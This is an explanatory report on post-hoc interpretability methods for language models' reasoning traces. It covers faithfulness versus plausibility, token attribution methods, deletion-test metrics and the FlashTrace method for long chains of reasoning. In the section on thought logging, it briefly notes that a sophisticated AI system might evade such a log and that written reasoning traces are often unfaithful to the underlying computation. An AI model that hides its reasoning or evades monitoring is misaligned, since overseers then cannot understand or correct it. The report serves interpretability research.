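# Evaluating post-hoc interpretability methods for sequential reasoning in language models

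## What would it take to explain how a model reached an answer step by step?

Post-hoc interpretability is the study of a trained neural network after it has produced an output, to find out why it produced that output. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) notes that existing explanation methods have mostly targeted static models that make one prediction in one step. For example, when a classifier labels a film review "positive", a method scores each word of the review for its part in the label. Language models now answer hard questions by first writing a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words before the answer. Explaining such an answer means explaining a decision sequence, which is the order in which the model adopts, drops and commits to intermediate conclusions.

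### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens are usually close to whole words, while other languages split more finely. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling step then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", the program appends "all" to the text and runs the model again. Now "the" is the most likely next token, at 0.77. This process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

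Models that work this way are autoregressive. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{T}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th of the text's $T$ tokens.

Each factor depends on all the text before it, whether the user typed it or the model generated it. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) calls the mechanism "strikingly simple", and from the outside it is, since the same predictor is applied repeatedly to its own output.

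A single run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its parts. The network first replaces each token with a vector, then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token position it holds an activation, a list of numbers. A layer adds to the activation it receives, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

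$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at one position after layer $\ell$. The attention term carries information from one position to another. Each of its components, called heads, computes a weight for every position up to the current one, forms a weighted sum of the activations there, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result at the current position. The feed-forward term works on one position at a time. One reading that Ferrando and colleagues describe treats it as a lookup, in which learned detectors respond to patterns in the activation and each adds a stored vector in proportion to its response. After the last layer $L$, the network converts the activation at the final position into probabilities:

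$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN rescales the vector, the learned matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole text, because no position can use information from later ones. The model in that work has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. In a model of that size, a thousand-token trace produces about 131 million numbers, counting one activation per layer and position.

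### Steps across layers and steps across tokens

A model asked "What is the birthplace of the author of *The Origin of Species*?" may answer "Shrewsbury" at once. The question has two hops, from the book to Charles Darwin and from Darwin to the town. Darwin, the "bridge entity", appears nowhere in the text, so if the model identifies him at all, it does so in its activations, before it produces the first token of the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls this implicit reasoning. In one set of experiments it reviews, early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to complete the second hop.

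A model can also reach the same word without going through Darwin, by linking the book directly to the town, if the two appeared together often enough in its training data. The printed answer doesn't show which route the model took. Pan and colleagues report that models often take such shortcuts, and that in one study performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded them.

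The fixed number of layers also limits how many dependent steps of implicit reasoning a model can do in one pass. Theoretical work in the survey shows that some problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, need more serial computation as the input grows than a fixed number of layers can supply.

Writing things down gets around the ceiling. A school arithmetic problem that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce has Beth bake four batches of two dozen cookies and share them among 16 people. The worked solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6. When a model writes this out, "96" becomes part of its input. The pass that produces the "6" does not have to redo the multiplication, because an attention head can fetch the result from the text. Pan and colleagues describe the written trace as an external memory, and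 the depth of the whole computation now grows with the number of tokens. (Latent reasoning models, the subject of *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), are a borderline case: they generate extra intermediate states as vectors, with no readable words.)

In practice, the two kinds of step occur together. Each token of the cookie solution comes from a full forward pass, which can include implicit steps of its own. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of a model that tried to answer directly from the question while also following the written procedure. The two attempts converged in later layers, but someone reading the trace would have seen only the procedure.

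### Faithful, plausible, causal

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing how it works. The alternative is to design a model to be transparent from the start, as with a decision tree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and abandons autoregressive generation, partly because measuring a token's contribution requires comparing the result with and without it, and an autoregressive model has no natural way to represent an empty position. But designing a model to be transparent doesn't guarantee that it will be, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc explanation.

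Their paper is also the usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, on which the rest of this report depends. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached any answer. So neither approval from readers nor improved performance by users measures faithfulness. People cannot judge it by inspection either, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For a judge looking at a prediction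 that a defendant will reoffend, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging it as yes or no. Researchers have not settled on how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that they rely on proxies with differing assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models. Reasoning traces are especially easy to mistake for faithful explanations because they already read like explanations.

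*Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. An experiment that David Chalmers discusses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows why intervention gives stronger evidence for an explanation. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from activations, to identify the colour of the disc on each square. The probe succeeded, which showed that the activations correlated with the board, but the network might have carried this information without using it. So the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black disc on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves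 changed to suit the altered board.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) connects this to a philosophical account of causation in which a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if someone changed the state in question. For the birthplace question, the explanation "the model went by way of Darwin" implies that replacing the internal representation of Darwin with that of Shakespeare should shift the answer toward Stratford-upon-Avon. If the answer stayed at Shrewsbury, that would count against the explanation, even if a probe could reliably find Darwin in the activations.

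### What a process adds

For a single output, the model is a function $y=f(x)$, and it makes sense to ask which parts of $x$ mattered for $y$. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI agents, which call software tools and act on the results. An agent produces a trajectory of states, actions and observations, and people want to know, for example, why it abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from an error. A reasoning trace without tools is a simpler trajectory, in which the state is the text so far and each action extends it. An explanation of a trajectory has to establish what the model decided and when, what each step depended on, and what else could have happened.

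Identifying the model's decisions looks easy in the cookie solution because every intermediate conclusion has its own line. Real traces contain restatements, false starts and checks that change nothing, and some decisions may not appear in the text. For example, a model may infer "Darwin" internally and then answer "Shrewsbury" without writing his name. The sentences in a trace therefore don't match the model's decisions one to one.

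It is harder to tell from the text when a model settled on its answer. A model can write "so the answer is 6" long after 6 had become nearly certain. One way to check is to stop the trace partway, sample many continuations to a final answer (rollouts), and count how often they arrive at 6. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracks this likelihood through whole traces and sorts the resulting curves into six patterns. Models that ended up wrong had rarely been committed to the wrong answer from the start. In a model with its extended "thinking" mode switched on, the wrong answer became likely gradually more often than suddenly, so some traces may have no single moment of decision.

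The steps also depend on one another. The final 6 depends on 96 and 16, and the 96 depends on 8 and 12. If the model had written 86 by mistake, the result of the division would probably have been wrong too. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this kind of error propagation among the main risks of multi-step systems. Dependence between steps also creates a difficulty that single predictions do not have. A classifier that labels a film review is given text from outside, whereas late in a long trace most of the input is text that the model itself wrote. A score that credits the "6" to the "96" is correct, but it does not explain where the 96 came from.

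Finally, an explanation has to account for the other traces the model could have sampled. On another run it might have divided first, giving each person one and a half cookies per batch, and then multiplied by four to reach the same 6. In that case, the answer did not require the multiplication by 12. Resampling methods apply this idea by replacing a step and observing the distribution of final answers. For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took a particular action at that point rather than one of the available alternatives. They add that explanations of individual steps need some mechanism for combining them into an account of the whole.

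### Thought logging

Chalmers has proposed what amounts to a specification for such an explanation. The proposal starts from propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or assigning it a probability. On this view, finding which concepts are active in a model is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the full proposition is known, it matters whether the model holds it as a belief or as a goal.

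A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system, along with relevant facts about its environment, and output a running list of the system's attitudes. Chalmers gives the example of a chess player whose log lists the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence (subjective probability) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An extension called reason logging would link earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form, and mechanism logging would record the internal mechanisms behind each entry.

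Of the four demands, the basic log covers what and when, and reason logging covers dependence. Logs cover the fourth, alternatives, less well. A fuller log could include judgements about rival moves, but even a complete record of what happened does not by itself show what the player would have done with a credence of 0.3 instead of 0.8. Finding that out requires intervening or running the system again.

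Chalmers thinks a complete thought log is probably impossible, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A log would therefore have to keep to active or especially significant attitudes. No broad and reliable technique for producing one exists yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A sophisticated system might also find ways to evade the log. Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires by adopting a looser notion of these attitudes, on which even a thermostat has a goal. He considers reasoning traces often unfaithful and very likely incomplete as thought logs, although they are already in sentences. The main advantage over the human case is that researchers can inspect nearly everything a network computes and test what it would do under other conditions.

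Four families of post-hoc method use that access. Feature attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, score each part of the input for its contribution to a chosen output. Activation analysis reads information out of activations with probes and related tools, or replaces activations with those from another run to see whether the output changes. Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. Circuit tracing maps how such learned features influence one another and the next token on a particular prompt.

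## What does feature attribution say about a single generated token?

Most feature attribution methods come from work on classifiers. Walker and Ewetz (2025) explain in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that these methods also apply to language models because producing one token is itself a classification, with the vocabulary as the labels.

Suppose the text so far is "New York" and the next token is "City". We want to explain the logit of "City", the number the network gives that token before softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. Suppose the logit is 6 with both words present. It falls to 2 if a neutral placeholder replaces "New", to 1 if the placeholder replaces "York", and to 0 if it replaces both. Attribution methods differ in how much of the 6 they assign to each word.

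### Removing tokens

The simplest method is to remove each word in turn and record how much the token's logit drops. Removing "New" lowers it by 4 and removing "York" lowers it by 5. These drops add up to 9, which is more than the total effect to be explained, because each word gets full credit for the pair's joint effect. The opposite error occurs when words are redundant. If either word alone were enough for a logit of 6, removing one would change nothing, and both would score zero.

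Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs, avoid both errors. The analyst starts from the placeholders, adds the words one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each word adds. "New" adds 1 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so it gets 2.5. "York" adds 2 or 5 and gets 3.5, and the two scores now sum to 6. The same result follows from the drops. If $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_{12}$ are the drops from masking the first word, the second, and both, then

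$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(D_1+D_{12}-D_2)=\tfrac12\,(4+6-5)=2.5$$

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to divide credit between the image and the text of a prompt, where there are only two things to mask. For $n$ separate tokens there are $n!$ possible orders, and a single order takes $n$ runs of the network. Many of those runs use partly masked text unlike anything in the model's training data.

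### Integrated Gradients

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient is the slope of the output as an input changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every token. To use slopes in the example, let $x_1$ stand for "New" and $x_2$ for "York", each running from 0 (the placeholder) to 1 (the real word). The function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+2x_2+3x_1x_2$$

matches all four logits. At the actual text, where both inputs are 1, the slopes are 4 and 5, so multiplying slope by input repeats the overcount.

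Slopes can also miss a contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero even though it alone caused the rise.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of the input, to the actual input $x$:

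$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at every point on the line. The slope for "New" is $1+3\alpha$, which averages 2.5, and the slope for "York" is $2+3\alpha$, which averages 3.5. The scores sum to 6, as they must, because the method satisfies an identity called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

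The network represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and integrated gradients scores the token by summing the attributions of the numbers in that vector. In practice, a program approximates the method's integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points were enough.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

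The case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms. For example, an input that the function ignores should score zero, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Among methods that integrate slopes along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line satisfies all the axioms, including equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs consider only a class of methods chosen in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

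The baseline is another assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for text, whereas Walker and Ewetz use the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) object in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that someone explaining a real prediction can't tune this choice against a known correct explanation.

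### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no baseline run. It starts with the logit and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each component's share among whatever fed into it. Ideally the shares in every layer add up to the same total. For a linear layer, in which component $j$ has the value $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

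where $R_j$ is the share that $j$ holds and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The standard rules did not suit attention, which multiplies two computed quantities together. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) added rules for it. The method gives each of two multiplied quantities half the credit, and normalisation layers pass their share back unchanged. It approximates the softmax inside attention as linear and assigns part of the credit to a constant term, so the token scores need not sum exactly to the logit. For the toy function, the rules first divide the 6 into terms worth 1, 2 and 3, then split the 3 from the product equally between the two tokens, giving "New" a total of 2.5 and "York" 3.5.

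AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. In tests on a Llama 2 model predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance and in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two effects. AttnLRP scored 10.93, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and random scores about zero. Later results were mixed. When Arras and colleagues checked whether scores picked out the subject that determines a verb's form, AttnLRP did best on Llama 3 models, but another method beat it on GPT-2. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier raised an objection in principle, showing that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

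*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent variant, brings the baseline back. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with end-of-sequence tokens replacing the part to be explained, then traces the difference in the response's log-probability backwards. The scores sum exactly to that difference. They are also signed, so a token can count for or against a response. The sign matters when a passage contains rival answers, as in one of the paper's examples, which mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton.

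### The deletion test, RISE and MAS

The usual way to check whether the scores are right is a deletion test. The analyst masks tokens in order from highest score to lowest, and after each step measures the probability of the original output. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall early. RISE is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.

In the toy example, all the methods rank "York" first. Masking it reduces the logit from 6 to 1, or 0.17 of its original value, and masking "New" as well reduces it to 0. The area under the curve through 1, 0.17 and 0 is 0.33. Masking "New" first would leave 0.33 of the logit after one step and give an area of 0.42. A smaller area is better on this test, so the ranking with "York" on top scores better.

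RISE depends only on how the attribution ranks the tokens. A method that gave "York" 5.9 and "New" 0.1 would get the same score as one that gave them 3.5 and 2.5. Walker, Simon and colleagues therefore proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which also compares the share of the output that remains at each step with the share of the attribution that remains. A mismatch raises the score, and as with RISE, lower is better.

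Attribution scores can do well on MAS without dividing the credit fairly. Removing "York" leaves 17% of the logit, but the Shapley scores give "New" 42% of the credit, which counts as a mismatch. Scores of 5 for "York" and 1 for "New" would match perfectly, even though they give "York" the whole benefit of a pairing that needs both words.

Liang and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3-8B, masking the prompt in 20 steps and rescoring the same stored response each time. Over 13 tasks and 1,243 examples, *DeltaTrace* had the lowest (best) RISE of seven methods on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. On mathematics problems its RISE was 0.23, against 0.37 for AttnLRP and 0.38 for a simple perturbation method. *DeltaTrace* may owe part of that lead to the fact that it and the test both use an end-of-sequence token to represent a missing token.

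Their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, show the risk of relying on one measure. AttnLRP had the worst RISE score of the seven methods there, but it was the best at recovering the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, finding all of them for 42 of 48 questions. The sample is small, and the recovery test ranked whole sentences instead of tokens, but the disagreement between the two measures resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

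In a deletion test, the generated token's probability may fall because a text full of masked tokens is unlike the model's training data, a weakness Sundararajan and colleagues described in 2017. A method called ReAGent addresses this by using a second language model to suggest natural replacements. That makes the input more ordinary, but the result then depends on what the second model suggests.

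### Five choices behind every score

With a classifier, it is at least clear what the input and the output are. In a language model, each token it produces is an output at one step and an input at the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores therefore have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract. The initials spell SCOPE:

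- the score, which is the number under explanation, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, meaning whatever the analyst holds fixed;
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a longer span;
- the process by which the model generates text;
- the eligible features, which are the parts that can receive credit.

A token that is held fixed stays in the forward pass and still affects the prediction, but Integrated Gradients, for example, does not vary it between the baseline and its real value.

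Nguyen works through a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black", to which the model replies "Le chien est noir". For a model that writes from left to right, there are three common settings:

| Setting | What the analyst explains | What stays fixed | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
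| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | the French sentence | the prompt |

In the local setting, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est". This is reasonable, since those words make an adjective likely and help to determine its form. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the French words can't receive credit, and the score concentrates on "black", which "noir" translates. The span-level setting adds up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, each given the ones before it. "Dog" can now receive credit for helping to produce "chien", even though that contribution had little to do with the choice of "noir".

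All three sets of scores can come from the same model, text and method, but reading one set as if it were another leads to errors. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy when someone treats scores for the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt.

Suppose a developer wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact, and the local scores for the invented word give nearly all the credit to the preceding words of the summary. The source document may still have contributed to the error, because the credit was divided between the document and text the model had just written, some of which may itself have come from the document. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and score the document alone. The developer might respond to the first analysis by changing how the model generates text, and to the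 second by fixing a passage in the source.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, which answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in at most 16 tokens each. The baseline was a vector of zeros, and the score was the logit of each generated token. In the local setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question received 25%, and the system prompt received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text, which tends to attract attention in these models even though it carries no content.

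Even in these very short answers, the model's own words received slightly more attribution than the question. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in long reasoning traces, the model's own words receive most of the attribution.

The choice of setting changes the order of the prompt tokens as well as the totals. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. On average, the two rankings shared 56% of their top five tokens.

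Changing the score had a similar effect, even with the same target token:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because log-probability always rises with probability. At any single point, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two rank the inputs identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a whole line. Using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the line where the token is likely, which can change the ranking.

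A further experiment involved Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. At some layers of this model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real text, the router may switch to a different set of experts, which makes the output jump. The slopes on either side of a jump don't reflect its size, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the logit.

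Nguyen measured the shortfall as a percentage of that change on 60 questions. When the router was free to switch experts, the median error was 56% with 20 points on the line, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so using more points did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts to the one made on the real text, the error fell steadily, from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. The completeness identity therefore depends on what the analyst chooses to hold fixed.

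The evidence on the generation process is weaker. Nguyen compared OLMoE with Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked positions over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right. Steerling-8B's error generally shrank as the number of points grew, reaching 18% with 256 points in one version. However, the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which might explain the contrast.

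### When completeness and deletion disagree

The OLMoE scores did reasonably well on perturbation tests, even though they fail the completeness identity badly. Nguyen masked up to 12 positions in order of score and compared the effect with that of masking in random orders. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of target tokens. In the reverse test, which restores tokens instead of masking them, it did better for 78%. The ranking tended to do slightly worse for target tokens with a large completeness error, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.22).

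The rankings beat a random order, but these numbers do not show that they are close to the best possible. The numbers do show that the completeness error is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful. Satisfying completeness does not guarantee a useful ranking either. In the "New York" example, scores of 6 and 0 satisfy completeness just as well as 3.5 and 2.5, whichever word gets the 6. Nguyen also cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing on some practical tasks, such as detecting that a model relies on a misleading feature.

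Nguyen recommends matching the test to the question. A test should mask only the tokens that could receive credit, leave the rest in place, and measure the same score that the attribution explained. If the target is a whole response, the analyst should rescore the original response rather than let the model write a new one, because the attribution explained the original response's score.

### From one token to a sequence

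Even an attribution that is correct by all these standards shows little about how the model got from input to output. When the model answers "Shrewsbury" to the question about the birthplace of the author of *The Origin of Species*, the high scores might fall on "birthplace", "author" and the title of the book. The scores could look the same whether or not the model identified Darwin as an intermediate step.

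Relevance propagation can go somewhat further because it also scores neurons inside the model. Given the text "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues traced the prediction "Arctic" to a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron linked to sweets, the model completed the sentence with a candy store instead. However, this is evidence about the inside of one forward pass, and it comes from changing activations rather than from the token scores.

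Token scores also provide limited evidence about alternatives, because they concern the probability of words the model has already written. Masking "black" may make "noir" less likely, but the drop in probability doesn't show whether the model would instead have written "blanc", asked for clarification or stopped. An analyst can explain the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, as Arras and colleagues did for singular and plural verbs, but must first know which alternative to consider.

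The largest gap appears when the answer depends on intermediate results. In the cookie problem, the model's text already contains the 96 by the time it writes the final "6". A prompt-conditioned attribution holds that text fixed, so the "two dozen" in the question may get a score close to zero. A deletion test would confirm the score, because 96 divided by 16 is still 6 when "two dozen" is masked and the 96 is left in place. But if the user had asked about three dozen cookies and the model had started again, it should have written 144 and then 9.

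Both results are correct. The first measures the direct effect of "two dozen" on the last token, and the second includes its effect on everything the model wrote in between. Adding up the direct scores for every token in the trace does not give the second result. Walker and Ewetz note that this common shortcut gives each generated token equal weight and ignores the influence of generated tokens on one another. In one of their arithmetic examples, it scored two sentences of the problem too low, even though the model needed them for its answer.

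## Can attribution be traced back through a long chain of reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, most of the attribution for the answer goes to that reasoning. Pan and colleagues, who introduced the FlashTrace method, measured this on Qwen-3 8B. In their task, statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" are scattered through filler text, and the model has to follow the chain of assignments. The model answered correctly with and without written reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%.

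The scores also became worse at finding the evidence. The recovery rate, which Pan and colleagues define as the fraction of truly relevant input tokens that appear in the top 10% of the ranking, fell from 26% to below 10%. The ranking leaves out tokens the model wrote, so the drop means that relevant input tokens ranked lower relative to other input tokens.

They call this absorption. The effect is expected, since direct scores give "two dozen" little or no credit for the final 6 in the cookie problem, but the exact numbers are less reliable. The pilot study used a single example, and the main text describes relevance propagation with AttnLRP, while the appendix says the baseline's recovery figures came from a perturbation method.

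One way to trace attribution back is to attribute the answer to the reasoning, then the reasoning to the input, but this is slow with standard methods. They explain one token at a time, so a reasoning trace of $M$ tokens needs $M$ separate runs, each covering all $N$ tokens of the context. Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a single output of 5,000 tokens.

### How FlashTrace works

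FlashTrace takes its basic score from an earlier line of work that includes Information Flow Routes (IFR). Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used a single forward pass to draw a graph of the token representations and computations that mattered most for a prediction. The method relies on the fact that, after an attention layer, the activation $y$ at one position is a sum that includes a contribution $z$ from each token the position attended to. The proximity score measures how much smaller $y$ would be without $z$:

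$$\text{Proximity}(z,y)=\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$. Suppose $y=(3,-1)$, made up of $(4,0)$ from one token and $(-1,-1)$ from another, so $\lVert y\rVert_1=4$. Removing the first contribution lowers this by 2, so the first token scores 2. Removing the second leaves it at 4, so the second token scores 0, even though it changed both numbers in $y$. The score can't detect a token that mainly works against the others.

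The second idea removes most of the cost. Instead of scoring each target token separately, FlashTrace adds up the activations of the whole target span $S$ and scores each source token against the total. The contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ times a vector $v_j$, which is the same for every $i$. So the sum over the span simplifies:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}$$

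The program handles each long vector once per source token instead of once per pair of tokens. If activations contain $D$ numbers, the work in each layer falls from about $MND$ to $N(M+D)$. The remaining $MN$ term only involves adding single attention weights, and in practice the work grows roughly with $N$. However, two contributions with opposite signs can cancel before the program scores them.

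The third idea is the recursive hop. FlashTrace first explains the answer, which gives every earlier token a share of the credit. It then takes the reasoning tokens as a new target, weights each by the share it just received, and runs the same calculation again. Suppose the first pass puts 0.1 of the credit on the input and 0.9 on the reasoning. If the next pass gives the input 0.4 of the credit for that reasoning, the input's total is

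$$0.1+0.9\times0.4=0.46$$

The other 0.54 is still on the reasoning. If another hop also gave the input 0.4, the total would rise to 0.676, and with enough hops it would approach 1. In general, with $\rho_j$ as the share left on the reasoning at hop $j$ and $w_I^{(k)}$ as the input's scores at hop $k$,

$$w_{\text{final}}=w_I^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Big)\,w_I^{(k)}$$

Pan and colleagues use one recursive hop in their main experiments. On a strict reading, one hop isn't enough to trace the final 6 in the cookie solution back to the "two dozen" in the question, because three steps separate them.

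### What the tests found

Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with five other methods on examples that the model had answered correctly, usually 100 per task. The synthetic tasks came from RULER, a long-text benchmark, with texts set to 1,024 tokens. In "needle" tasks, the model must find facts hidden in unrelated essays. MATH consists of competition problems, and MorehopQA adds steps, such as arithmetic, to questions that already require combining facts.

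| Task | Measure | FlashTrace | IFR | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle (6 versions) | recovery, higher is better | 8–56% | 1–58% | 8–25% |
| Variable tracking (4 versions) | recovery, higher is better | 51–76% | 14–25% | 17–23% |
| HotpotQA | recovery, higher is better | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | RISE, lower is better | 0.033 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| MATH | RISE, lower is better | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
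| MorehopQA | RISE, lower is better | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.286 |

FlashTrace is clearly faster than the other methods. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while IFR, the next fastest, took over 38 minutes. Its gain in accuracy is less clear. The gain is large on variable tracking but very small on MATH, where FlashTrace leads IFR by 0.006 on RISE and by somewhat more on MAS (0.446 against 0.490).

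The variable-tracking gap also shrank when Liang and colleagues, who developed DeltaTrace, repeated the comparison on the same released examples. On the two versions where both groups selected the top 10% of tokens, IFR recovered 81% and 70% of the evidence, up from 14% and 25%. AttnLRP improved just as sharply. FlashTrace, run with three hops, stayed near its old level at 72% and 68%. One difference is that Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage, which kept the question and formatting out of the top 10%. If that explains the change, the older methods had originally ranked most of the evidence high among the passage tokens but below tokens from the question and formatting.

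What did the hop itself contribute? Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops on MorehopQA:

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper says that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but the scores on this dataset barely change. FlashTrace beats IFR's 0.146 even without recursion, so its lead here seems to come from scoring the whole answer span at once rather than from tracing credit back through the reasoning.

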